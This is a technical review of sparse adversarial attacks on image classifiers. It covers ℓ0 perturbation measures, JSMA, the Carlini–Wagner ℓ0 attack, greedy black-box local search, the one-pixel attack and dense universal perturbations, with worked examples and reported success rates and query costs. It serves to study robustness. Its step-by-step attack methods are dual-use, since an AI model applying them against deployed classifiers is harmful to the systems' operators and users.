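# Sparse adversarial attacks on image classifiers: access, cost and universal perturbations

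## What a sparse attack is and what the attacker may know

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the image that makes the classifier return a different label, although a person would still recognise the same object. Most work on these perturbations concerns faint changes spread over the whole image. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, but it can change them as much as the image format allows. The changed pixels are usually visible as specks of odd colour.

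Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, give raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign as a natural event of this kind. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, are more interested in diagnosis. They argue that an attack that changes as few values as possible identifies the inputs on which the classifier's decision depends most, and that it can expose weaknesses that attacks with faint, dense changes miss.

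### Measuring a perturbation

Let $x$ be the image, $c(x)$ the class that the classifier predicts for it, and $r$ the perturbation. Modas and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as the solution of a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+r) \neq c(x).$$

The attacker looks for the smallest change $r$ that alters the prediction for an image $x$. The predicted class changes at the decision boundary, so this is the shortest path from $x$ across that boundary, and $p$ determines how length is measured. Attacks on real images also need a box constraint, which keeps every value of $x+r$ in the valid range, such as 0 to 1.

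Take an image of only four values and the perturbation $r = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$. Its ℓ0 norm is the number of non-zero entries, 2. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.7. Its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, 0.5, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 0.4. Now compare $s = (0.2,\ 0.2,\ -0.2,\ 0.2)$. Under ℓ2 (0.4) and ℓ∞ (0.2), $s$ is the smaller perturbation. Under ℓ0 (4) and ℓ1 (0.8), $r$ is. (Doubling every entry of $r$ doubles the other three measures and leaves ℓ0 at 2. Strictly speaking, that disqualifies ℓ0 as a norm, but the name has stuck.)

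The ℓ0 count is itself ambiguous, because each colour pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values. Cinà and colleagues count values, while others count pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has separate modes for single values, whole pixels and groups. A limit of $k$ pixels allows every change that a limit of $k$ colour values allows, because $k$ values lie in at most $k$ pixels. It also allows more, because the attacker can change all three values in each pixel, or $3k$ values in total.

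*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of unit matters by running the same random search with budgets counted in pixels and in colour values. It reports robust error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including those it got wrong from the start. On a VGG network for ImageNet (photographs of 224×224 pixels in 1,000 classes), a budget of 50 pixels gave an error of 98.2% and a budget of 50 colour values gave 92.8%. The gap was far wider on a classifier with some resistance, a CIFAR-10 network (32×32 images, ten classes) adversarially trained against ℓ1 perturbations, where 24 pixels gave 81.0% and 24 colour values gave 38.3%. An ℓ0 budget of 24 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts pixels or colour values.

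Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label $t$, so the constraint becomes $c(x+r)=t$. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one.

The minimisation above describes a minimum-norm attack. A fixed-budget attack instead limits the size of $r$ and, within that limit, minimises a loss that falls as the classifier comes closer to an error. A common choice is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. *AttackBench* (2024) describes the minimum-norm problem as more complex, since the attack has to find a valid adversarial example and also minimise its perturbation. However, one run is enough to measure the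 success rate at every budget $k$, which Cinà and colleagues do by counting the images whose perturbation has at most $k$ non-zero entries. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each $k$, but it does not need to change fewer than $k$ pixels, and Sparse-RS always changes all $k$. Sparse-AutoAttack, the evaluation standard described in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), uses a fixed pixel budget. It combines two gradient-based attacks with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

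### Why the fewest pixels are hard to find

A minimum-ℓ0 attack has to choose which pixels to change and what values to give them. A 32×32 image contains about 9.3 trillion different sets of five pixels. The attacker also can't move gradually from one set to another, because averaging two perturbations that each change a different single pixel gives one that changes both. The set of admissible perturbations is therefore non-convex, and the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient because it is always a whole number.

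Finding the sparsest solution to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations is a classic hard problem. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, note that it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. As far as they knew, solving it essentially requires searching through all subsets of the coefficient matrix's columns. The usual alternative is to minimise the ℓ1 norm, which is convex and turns the problem into a linear program that standard software solves efficiently. Candes and Tao proved that this recovers the sparsest solution exactly if that solution has few enough non-zero entries and every small group of columns is nearly orthonormal.

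That guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because they are not linear. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied ReLU networks, which consist of sums, multiplications by constants and the function $\max(x,0)$. Such a network can compute any Boolean formula, and they proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ℓ∞ and for every ℓp with $p>0$. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation for a network with $n$ neurons, unless P = NP. Replacing ℓ0 with ℓ1 makes the problem easy only if the attacker also replaces the network with a linear model.

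These worst-case results concern networks built to be difficult. Marro and Lombardi also compared a pool of seven heuristic attacks with exact solutions on small networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). The pool overestimated the true distance to the decision boundary by only 2% to 5% on average. Heuristics may therefore do well in practice, but on a large network nobody can check how far a given sparse perturbation is from the sparsest one.

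### From a flat boundary to DeepFool

Suppose the classifier has two classes and decides by the sign of a linear score, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Its decision boundary is the hyperplane where the score is zero. A perturbation $r$ moves $x$ onto this hyperplane exactly when $w^\top r = -f(x)$.

For the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|f(x)| = |w^\top r| \le \|w\|_2\|r\|_2$. No perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$ can reach the boundary, and one of exactly that length does so only if it points along $w$:

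$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Every coordinate with a non-zero weight moves. For the ℓ1 norm, Hölder's inequality gives $|f(x)| \le \max_j|w_j|\cdot\|r\|_1$, so the least possible cost is $|f(x)|/\max_j|w_j|$. The attacker reaches that minimum by putting the whole change on the coordinate $d$ with the largest absolute weight:

$$r_d = -\frac{f(x)}{w_d}, \qquad r_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq d.$$

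The reason is plain enough. Under ℓ1 a unit of change costs the same wherever it goes, so it should go where it moves the score most. Under ℓ2 the cost of a coordinate grows with the square of its change, and it pays to share the work. With $w=(1,2,4)$ and $f(x)=2.1$, the smallest steps are these:

| Norm minimised | Step $r$ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.1, −0.2, −0.4) | 3 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
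| ℓ1 | (0, 0, −0.525) | 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 3 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

If the decision boundary is flat, the sparsest perturbation is easy to find, even with the box constraint. The attacker ranks the coordinates by how far each can push the score within its valid range, then changes them in that order until the prediction flips. If the boundary is curved, the problem becomes combinatorial again because the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed.

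DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is the standard way to use the ℓ2 step on a real network. It replaces the network near the current point with its linear approximation, takes the shortest step to the resulting hyperplane, and repeats until the label changes. With many classes, there is one hyperplane for each class $k$ other than the original. For each of these classes, the algorithm computes the differences from the original class in score, $f'_k$, and gradient, $w'_k$. It then steps towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_2$. The steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

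DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 3.0% of the image's length and took 220 milliseconds each to find. An earlier optimisation method, which also sought the smallest perturbation, reached 3.9% in more than seven seconds. The paper also compares DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the same amount in one step. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations were about thirteen times shorter. This comparison exaggerates DeepFool's advantage because it measures length in ℓ2, while the fast gradient sign method takes the ℓ∞ step in the table above.

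With the ℓ1 step, the same loop produces sparse perturbations, but they can violate the box constraint. In the example, the third value has to fall by 0.525, which is impossible if it starts at 0.3. SparseFool builds on DeepFool to handle this constraint.

### What the attacker can observe

DeepFool needs the network's gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use, and *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) uses much the same categories for attackers who cannot see inside the model.

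A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can compute the derivative of a score with respect to every colour value in one forward and one backward pass. The sizes of the derivatives rank the colour values as candidates for change, and their signs show whether to increase or decrease each one.

A score-based attacker submits images and receives the score of every class. To estimate the derivative with respect to one input value, the attacker submits the image with that value raised by a small $h$ and again with it lowered by $h$, then divides the difference in score by $2h$. *ZOO* (2017) brought this finite-difference method to attacks on deep networks. It takes two queries per coordinate, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) points out. For a 224×224 colour image, one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, while Croce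 and colleagues allow Sparse-RS 10,000 for the whole attack. Score-based attackers therefore estimate only some coordinates at a time or average over a few random directions. They can also skip gradients, try random changes and keep those that improve the loss.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't estimate gradients by finite differences, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the label. The attacker can only check whether a given image is adversarial. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already adversarial, such as random noise, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, rejecting any step that makes the image no longer adversarial. This method suits ℓ2 attacks, but noise is an awkward starting point for a sparse attack because it differs from the original in nearly every pixel.

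An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker generates synthetic inputs, has the target label them, trains a separate network on the labeled inputs, and runs a white-box attack on that network. The gradients are exact only for the substitute, so the attack works only if the perturbation transfers to the target.

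An attacker who can compute gradients can also obtain the scores and read the label from them, so a label-only attack can run under any kind of direct access. But the attack that uses the most information does not necessarily find the smallest perturbation. Brendel and colleagues observe that non-differentiable components can mask a network's gradients, and that random components such as dropout spoil numerical estimates of them, without moving the decision boundary. A classifier may therefore withstand a gradient-based attack only because its gradients are masked.

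The computation these groups of attacks use is hard to compare because papers count a backward pass differently. Cinà and colleagues count it as one query, so they equate 1,000 steps of their gradient-based attack with 2,000 queries of Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts it as two forward passes, so the same run would count as 3,000 queries.

### Across images and across models

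DeepFool computes a fresh perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked instead for a single vector $v$ that works on most images. They set a size limit $\xi$ and a tolerated failure rate $\delta$, and require

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_x\big(c(x+v)\neq c(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A universal perturbation fools one network on many images. This differs from transferability, where a perturbation computed for one image on network A also fools network B on that image. Once the attacker has a universal perturbation $v$, they can attack a new image by adding $v$ to it, without further computation or trial queries. If the perturbations only transfer between networks, the attacker must still compute a new one for each image on a substitute network.

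A perturbation can work both across images and across networks, to different degrees. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed dense universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks and tested each on the other five. The one for VGG-19 changed the label of 77.8% of images on VGG-19 and of 53.6% to 73.5% on the other networks. The one for GoogLeNet changed the label of 78.9% of images on GoogLeNet but of only 39.2% to 46.2% on the others.

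## The first few-pixel attacks and their cost, 2015–2018

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers published four attacks that try to change only a few pixels of an image. Each works on one image at a time and uses a different method to avoid testing every combination of pixels. Two use the network's gradients, while the other two only submit altered images and read the scores. Better methods have since replaced all four, so their figures are of historical interest.

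### JSMA: searching over pairs of pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted white-box attack that does not need the network's training data.

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. JSMA condenses it into two numbers for each pixel $i$. If $Z_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $t$ is the target class, these are

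$$a_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

When $a_i$ is positive and $b_i$ is negative, brightening the pixel raises the target class's score and lowers the sum of the other classes' scores. The pixel's saliency is then the product $a_i|b_i|$, and the saliency map contains this value for every pixel.

Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so Papernot and colleagues rate pairs instead. For pixels $p$ and $q$ they compute $\alpha = a_p + a_q$ and $\beta = b_p + b_q$. Among the pairs with $\alpha>0$ and $\beta<0$, they choose the one with the highest rating, $-\alpha\beta$. In their example, one pixel has $a=5$ and $b=0.1$, and another has $a=-0.5$ and $b=-6$. Each fails one condition, but together they give $\alpha=4.5$ and $\beta=-5.9$, a valid pair with a rating of 26.55.

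The attack sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search, recomputes the derivatives and looks for the next pair. It never reverses a change, and it stops when the network returns the target label or when it reaches a limit on changed pixels.

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network, with 28×28 MNIST digits. They tried to turn each of 30,000 digits into the nine others, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of these 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels (4.02%) on average and took less than a second each. A version that darkens pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts. Volunteers recruited online correctly read 95.3% of the original digits and about 90% of the altered digits in which fewer than 14.29% of the pixels had changed.

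The derivatives take little computation on an image of any size, because the rule needs only two gradients per step, one for the target's score and one for the sum of the other scores. The search takes much more, because an image with $n$ entries has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and JSMA examines nearly all of them at every step.

| Image | Entries | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 784 | 306,936 |
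| 32×32, colour values | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| 224×224, pixels | 50,176 | 1,258,790,400 |
| 224×224, colour values | 150,528 | 11,329,264,128 |

An average MNIST attack changes 32 pixels in 16 steps, so it rates about 4.9 million pairs in under a second. At 4.9 million pairs per second, a single step over the colour values of a 224×224 image would take 38 minutes, and 16 steps would take about ten hours. Faster hardware shortens these times, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values in the image.

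Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran into this obstacle with Inception v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299×299 images. They estimated that the pair search would take $2^{36}$ operations per step and concluded that JSMA could not run. When they rated single pixels instead of pairs, its success rate fell sharply. Their results list JSMA with a 0% success rate on ImageNet because the full attack required too much computation to run.

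Later variants kept the pair search. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) describes one that searches only a shortlist of candidates, as small as 15% of the features, and cuts the running time by up to half. If the shortlist is a fixed share of the image, the number of pairs still grows quadratically with image size. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) drops the fixed target and picks the best pair over all classes, whether the pixels need to be brightened or darkened. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this version changed 14.9 pixels of a 28×28 image on average. It changes fewer pixels and takes fewer steps, but it has to rate every pair once for every class.

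### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack: starting from all pixels

JSMA starts with an empty set of changed pixels and adds to it. Carlini and Wagner start with all pixels and remove the ones that matter least. Their attack is also white-box and targeted, and it uses their ℓ2 attack as a subroutine. The ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\Big).$$

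The perturbation is $\delta$, and $f$ reaches zero when the target class's score equals the highest of the other scores. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to reaching the target class relative to keeping the perturbation small. The attack starts with a very small $c$ and doubles it until it finds an adversarial image. To satisfy the box constraint, it writes each value of the altered image as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and runs gradient descent on $w$.

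The ℓ0 attack repeats the following steps:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change $\delta_i$ by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel. This estimates how much the change contributes to the success.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it.
4. Start again from the current solution, and stop when the ℓ2 attack fails.

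The attack returns the last successful perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found that a simpler rule, freezing the pixel with the smallest change, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. (The Pointwise attack, which uses only the predicted label, later used similar pruning.) Carlini and Wagner's method is greedy, so a smaller set of pixels might also work.

They tested the attack on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, and it reached its target every time. The table gives the average number of changed pixels. For ImageNet, the "easiest" column shows their untargeted result, and the "hardest" column shows their result when the target was the least likely class.

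| Dataset | Pixels in image | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 89,401 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The 5.9 for CIFAR-10 makes the attack look slightly better than it is, because that network was only 80% accurate and an image it already gets wrong needs no change in the easiest case. The comparison with JSMA is clearest on MNIST, where each pixel has a single value. On the same network and for an average target, two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56 pixels, about three times as many as the new attack.

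Carlini and Wagner describe their few-pixel attack as the first published attack to achieve targeted misclassification on ImageNet, though it was slow there. Freezing one pixel per round, with a separate optimisation each time, would take about 770 rounds on an MNIST digit and about 89,000 on a 299×299 image. They report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, so on ImageNet this one presumably froze many pixels per round.

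Carlini and Wagner found their own attack 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, but only after they had made the JSMA code 50 times faster. They gave no exact timings because some of their implementations ran in parallel and others did not. *AutoAdversary* (2022) later timed several attacks on one type of graphics card, in a setting that also limited the size of each change. On CIFAR-10, JSMA was instead the slower attack, taking 4.5 times as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 33 times as long on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and JSMA had no ImageNet result.

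### Greedy local search: the same idea without gradients

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, studied how well an attacker could do without gradients. They began by picking a pixel at random, setting it to an extreme value and checking whether the label changed. At the strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried on CIFAR-10 changed the label. However, that setting puts the pixel's value far outside the valid range, so the result is weak evidence about real images.

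Their main attack is a greedy local search that always ends with a valid image. It needs the probability of the correct class and the predicted label, which makes it a score-based attack. In the first round, it picks 10% of the pixels at random and tries a strong change on each separately. It keeps the five pixels whose changes lower the probability of the correct class most and changes them together. In the next round, it tries only pixels in small squares around those five. It continues for at most 150 rounds.

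The attack uses the strong change in the trials only to rank the pixels. For the actual change, it multiplies the chosen pixel's values by 1.5, and any result outside the valid range wraps around to the other end. If the range is −1 to 1, for example, 0.8 becomes 1.2, which wraps to −0.8. The trial images may contain values outside the valid range, and a service that accepts only ordinary image files would not receive those values as intended.

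Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report the classifier's error before the attack and its robust error afterwards. If the images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, the attack success rate is the rise in error divided by the original accuracy. The table gives this rate for four of their networks, all without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales values between layers).

| Network and dataset | Image size | Error before | Error after | Success rate | Pixels changed | Seconds |
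|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 16.5% | 97.9% | 97% | 33 (3.24%) | 0.58 |
| Network in Network, STL10 | 96×96 | 35.5% | 52.7% | 27% | 108 (1.17%) | 6.42 |
| VGG CNN-S, ImageNet | 224×224 | 58.3% | 93.6% | 85% | 216 (0.43%) | 12.72 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 224×224 | 46.4% | 72.1% | 48% | 276 (0.55%) | 73.64 |

The attack almost always works on CIFAR-10, but on VGG-19 it fails on about half of the images that the network had classified correctly. The error of 72.1% makes the attack look more successful than this because it includes the nearly half of all images that the network already got wrong.

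The work grows more slowly with image size than JSMA's. The first round takes about 100 queries on a 32×32 image and 5,000 on a 224×224 one. Each later round takes at most 500 queries at any image size, but larger images need more rounds. At five pixels per round, changing 33 pixels takes 7 rounds and changing 276 takes 55, if no pixel changes twice. The average successful attack therefore takes at most roughly 3,100 queries on CIFAR-10 and 32,000 on VGG-19, and each query to the larger network also takes longer.

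The search partly recovers the information a gradient would have provided. On ImageNet, over 23% of the pixels the attack chose were among the 10% with the largest gradients, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Adversarial training on images from the attack improved resistance to new attacks by only 1% to 2% on average.

### The one-pixel attack: evolving a position and a colour

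Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, set the number of changed pixels in advance, usually to one. A 32×32 image allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes, since each of its 1,024 pixels can take any of 16.8 million colours. They searched these changes with differential evolution, a general optimisation method that needs no derivatives. The attacker only has to see class probabilities, so this too is a score-based attack.

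A candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In its usual form, differential evolution creates a new candidate from three existing ones by

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3}),$$

and Su and colleagues set $F=0.5$. If the three candidates sit at positions (10, 12), (20, 8) and (16, 4), the new one sits at (12, 14), and its colour follows by the same rule. When the candidates are far apart, the steps are large, and they shrink as the candidates gather around good solutions.

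Each new candidate is compared only with the one it would replace. A targeted attack keeps whichever gives the target class the higher probability, and an untargeted attack on ImageNet keeps whichever lowers the probability of the correct class more. Because a candidate doesn't have to beat the whole population, poor ones can remain for a while and keep the search from settling too early. The search runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. Candidates have 15 numbers for a three-pixel attack and 25 for a five-pixel attack.

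The best-known results come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on the competition site Kaggle. Altering one pixel changed the label of 63.5% to 72.9% of the images, depending on the network. These figures include images that the network already misclassified, and many Kaggle images contain blur, rotation or bad pixels. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images, the rates were 22.6% for an all-convolutional network, 31.4% for VGG and 35.2% for Network in Network.

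Images that the networks already misclassified explain only part of this drop. The all-convolutional network was about 87% accurate on the Kaggle set, so these images account for at most 13 points of its 46-percentage-point drop. Su and colleagues attribute the rest to cleaner images, which the networks classify more confidently, but they also changed some of the networks slightly. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up with the same search settings, uses the stricter count, which excludes images that were misclassified before the attack.

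Differential evolution found successful one-pixel changes that random sampling missed. On the Kaggle images, trying 100 random one-pixel changes per image fooled VGG on 15.6% of images, while differential evolution fooled it on 63.5%. The difference was smaller on the all-convolutional network, where random changes fooled it on 49.7% of images and differential evolution on 68.7%.

Successful attacks took 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average on the three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet, an ImageNet network. The 227×227 images used for AlexNet in this test have 50 times as many pixel positions as CIFAR-10 images, but Su and colleagues kept the same search limits for lack of time. The success rate on AlexNet was 16.04% on 150 images.

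### Few pixels, but no fast attack on large images

By 2017 it was clear that changing a handful of pixels is often enough to fool a classifier on a small image, and sometimes changing one is enough. Su and colleagues argued that their results remove the need to assume, as a common explanation of adversarial examples does, that many tiny changes add up to a large effect on the output. But their attack changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by 123 to 158 of 255 possible levels on average. The success of such a large change to one pixel doesn't rule out that faint, dense perturbations work by accumulation.

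There was still no fast, reliable method for large images. When Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool in 2018, they left JSMA and the one-pixel attack out of their ImageNet experiments because both took too much computation. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), they compared SparseFool with a random choice of pixels instead. SparseFool then replaced JSMA as the fast white-box method, running 4.7 times faster even on MNIST.

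*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced CornerSearch, a score-based attack. CornerSearch and then Sparse-RS replaced two earlier score-based attacks, the local search and the one-pixel attack. The CornerSearch comparison copied the local search's results from the paper that introduced the local search, because neither its code nor its networks were available. Newer gradient-based attacks such as σ-zero have replaced the Carlini–Wagner attack and do not need its separate optimisation for each round of frozen pixels.

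## One perturbation for many images: the dense case, 2016–2017

The early few-pixel attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, but a single universal perturbation can be used on many images. The first algorithm for finding universal perturbations produced dense ones, and most explanations of why such perturbations exist also concern the dense case.

### Adding up DeepFool steps

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation $v$ from a set $X$ of sample images. They choose a limit $\xi$ on its norm and a target fooling rate, set $v=0$, and then repeat the following steps:

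1. Take the next image $x_i$ in $X$. If adding $v$ already changes its label, skip it.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from $x_i+v$ to find a small step $\Delta v_i$ that changes the label.
3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$. If the result exceeds the norm limit, project it, which means replacing it with the closest vector that satisfies the limit.
4. After a full pass through $X$, stop if $v$ fools enough of the images. If not, make another pass.

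Under an ℓ2 limit, the projection shortens $v$ to length $\xi$ without changing its direction. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips every entry to the range from $-\xi$ to $\xi$.

One pass is often not enough, because the projection can undo earlier progress. Take two images, A and B, with two values each. A changes label once $v_1 \ge 1$, and B once $0.6v_1 + 0.8v_2 \ge 1$, so both lie at distance 1 from their boundaries. Let $\xi = 1.2$. The step for A gives $v=(1,0)$, which covers 0.6 of the distance to B's boundary. The step for B adds $(0.24, 0.32)$, and $v$ now has length 1.28. The projection shortens it to 1.2, giving $(1.16, 0.30)$, which still fools A but falls just short of B's boundary, so B needs another step in the next pass. The shortest vector that fools both images is $(1, 0.5)$, with length 1.12.

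The algorithm looks for any universal perturbation within the limit, not the smallest one. Each shuffle of $X$ gives a different perturbation. Five perturbations for GoogLeNet, each from a different shuffle, were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

### Fooling rates on new images and other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and limited either the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 2,000 or its ℓ∞ norm to 10. An average image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250, so both limits are about 4% of the corresponding image norm. The perturbations are barely visible. The table gives their fooling rates on 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used.

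| Network | ℓ2 limit of 2,000 | ℓ∞ limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The fooling rates on $X$ were at most 2.4 percentage points higher than on new images, so the perturbations hardly overfit. With 500 images in $X$, the perturbation still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images, although at least half of the 1,000 classes had no example in $X$.

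Across the 30 pairs of different networks, a transferred perturbation changed the label of 52% of images on average. The rate was 72% to 74% between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between VGG-F and CaffeNet. For all other pairs, it was between 39% and 64%.

With the perturbation added, GoogLeNet assigned most images to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm is untargeted. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

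Training VGG-F for five more epochs on a mixture of clean images and images with one of ten universal perturbations made it more robust, but a new perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. A second round of retraining brought no further improvement, with a fooling rate of 80.0%.

Later dense attacks are faster and stronger than the original algorithm. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) attributes the original's slowness to its processing one image at a time and its use of DeepFool. Later methods update $v$ directly with gradients, as if it were a set of network weights. In the survey's comparison of white-box attacks, the best fooling rate on VGG-16 is 97.4%, compared with 78.3% for the original.

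### Do different images share a way out?

A random perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fools only about 10% of images on CaffeNet, while the universal one fools 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the decision boundary.

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation $r(x)$ that moves an image $x$ to the decision boundary points along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Suppose $m$ images each lie at distance 1 from their own flat boundaries. One vector of length 1 moves every image to its boundary if the normals are identical, but the shortest such vector has length $\sqrt m$ if the normals are perpendicular to one another. A short universal perturbation is therefore possible if the normals of many images lie in a subspace of only a few dimensions.

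Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet by computing $r(x)$ for many images, scaling each vector to length 1 and making the vectors the columns of a matrix. Each singular value of this matrix measures how strongly the columns concentrate along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If all normals were parallel, as they are for a two-class linear classifier, only one singular value would be non-zero. The singular values for CaffeNet fell much faster than those of a matrix of random directions, so the normals of different images are strongly correlated.

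Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested whether these shared directions fool the classifier on new images. They drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of images that they had not used to find the subspace, almost four times the rate for a random vector from the whole image space.

The subspace only partly explains the result, since the algorithm's own perturbation fools more than twice as many images as a random vector from the subspace. One reason is that the random vector has a positive component along some normals and a negative one along others, so it pushes many images away from their nearest boundary. With two classes and flat boundaries, it would fool at most about half of the images, whatever its length.

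### Boundaries that curve around the image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved two theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, one formalizing the idea of shared normals and the other based on curvature. Both use the ℓ2 norm to measure length and assume for simplicity that every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary.

The theorem for flat boundaries assumes that almost all normals lie in a subspace of dimension $m$. It guarantees a vector $v$ of length at most

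$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

such that, for a share $1-\delta$ of images, either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label. (The full version allows the normals to lie slightly outside the subspace.) For $m=100$ and $\delta=0.2$, the bound is 82 times the distance to the boundary. The theorem has two weaknesses as an explanation of universal perturbations. It allows a different sign for each image, and the normals of deep networks need a large $m$, which makes the bound loose.

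Curvature removes the problem with the sign, because an image can cross a boundary that bends around it by moving sideways in either direction, whereas it never crosses a flat boundary by moving parallel to it. The 2017 analysis calls this kind of bending positive curvature. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius $R$ around a region that contains the image, and its nearest point is at distance 1 from the image. Moving sideways, the image reaches the circle after a distance of $\sqrt{2R-1}$. For $R=50$, this is about 10, so the image can reach even a gently curved boundary this way.

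The curvature theorem makes two assumptions:

- Near each image, a quadratic surface bounds the region in which the image keeps its label, and every point beyond that surface has another label.
- The images share a subspace of dimension $m$ in which the boundary bends around them. For almost every image and all but a share $\beta$ of the directions in the subspace, its curvature in the plane of that direction and the image's normal is at least $\kappa$.

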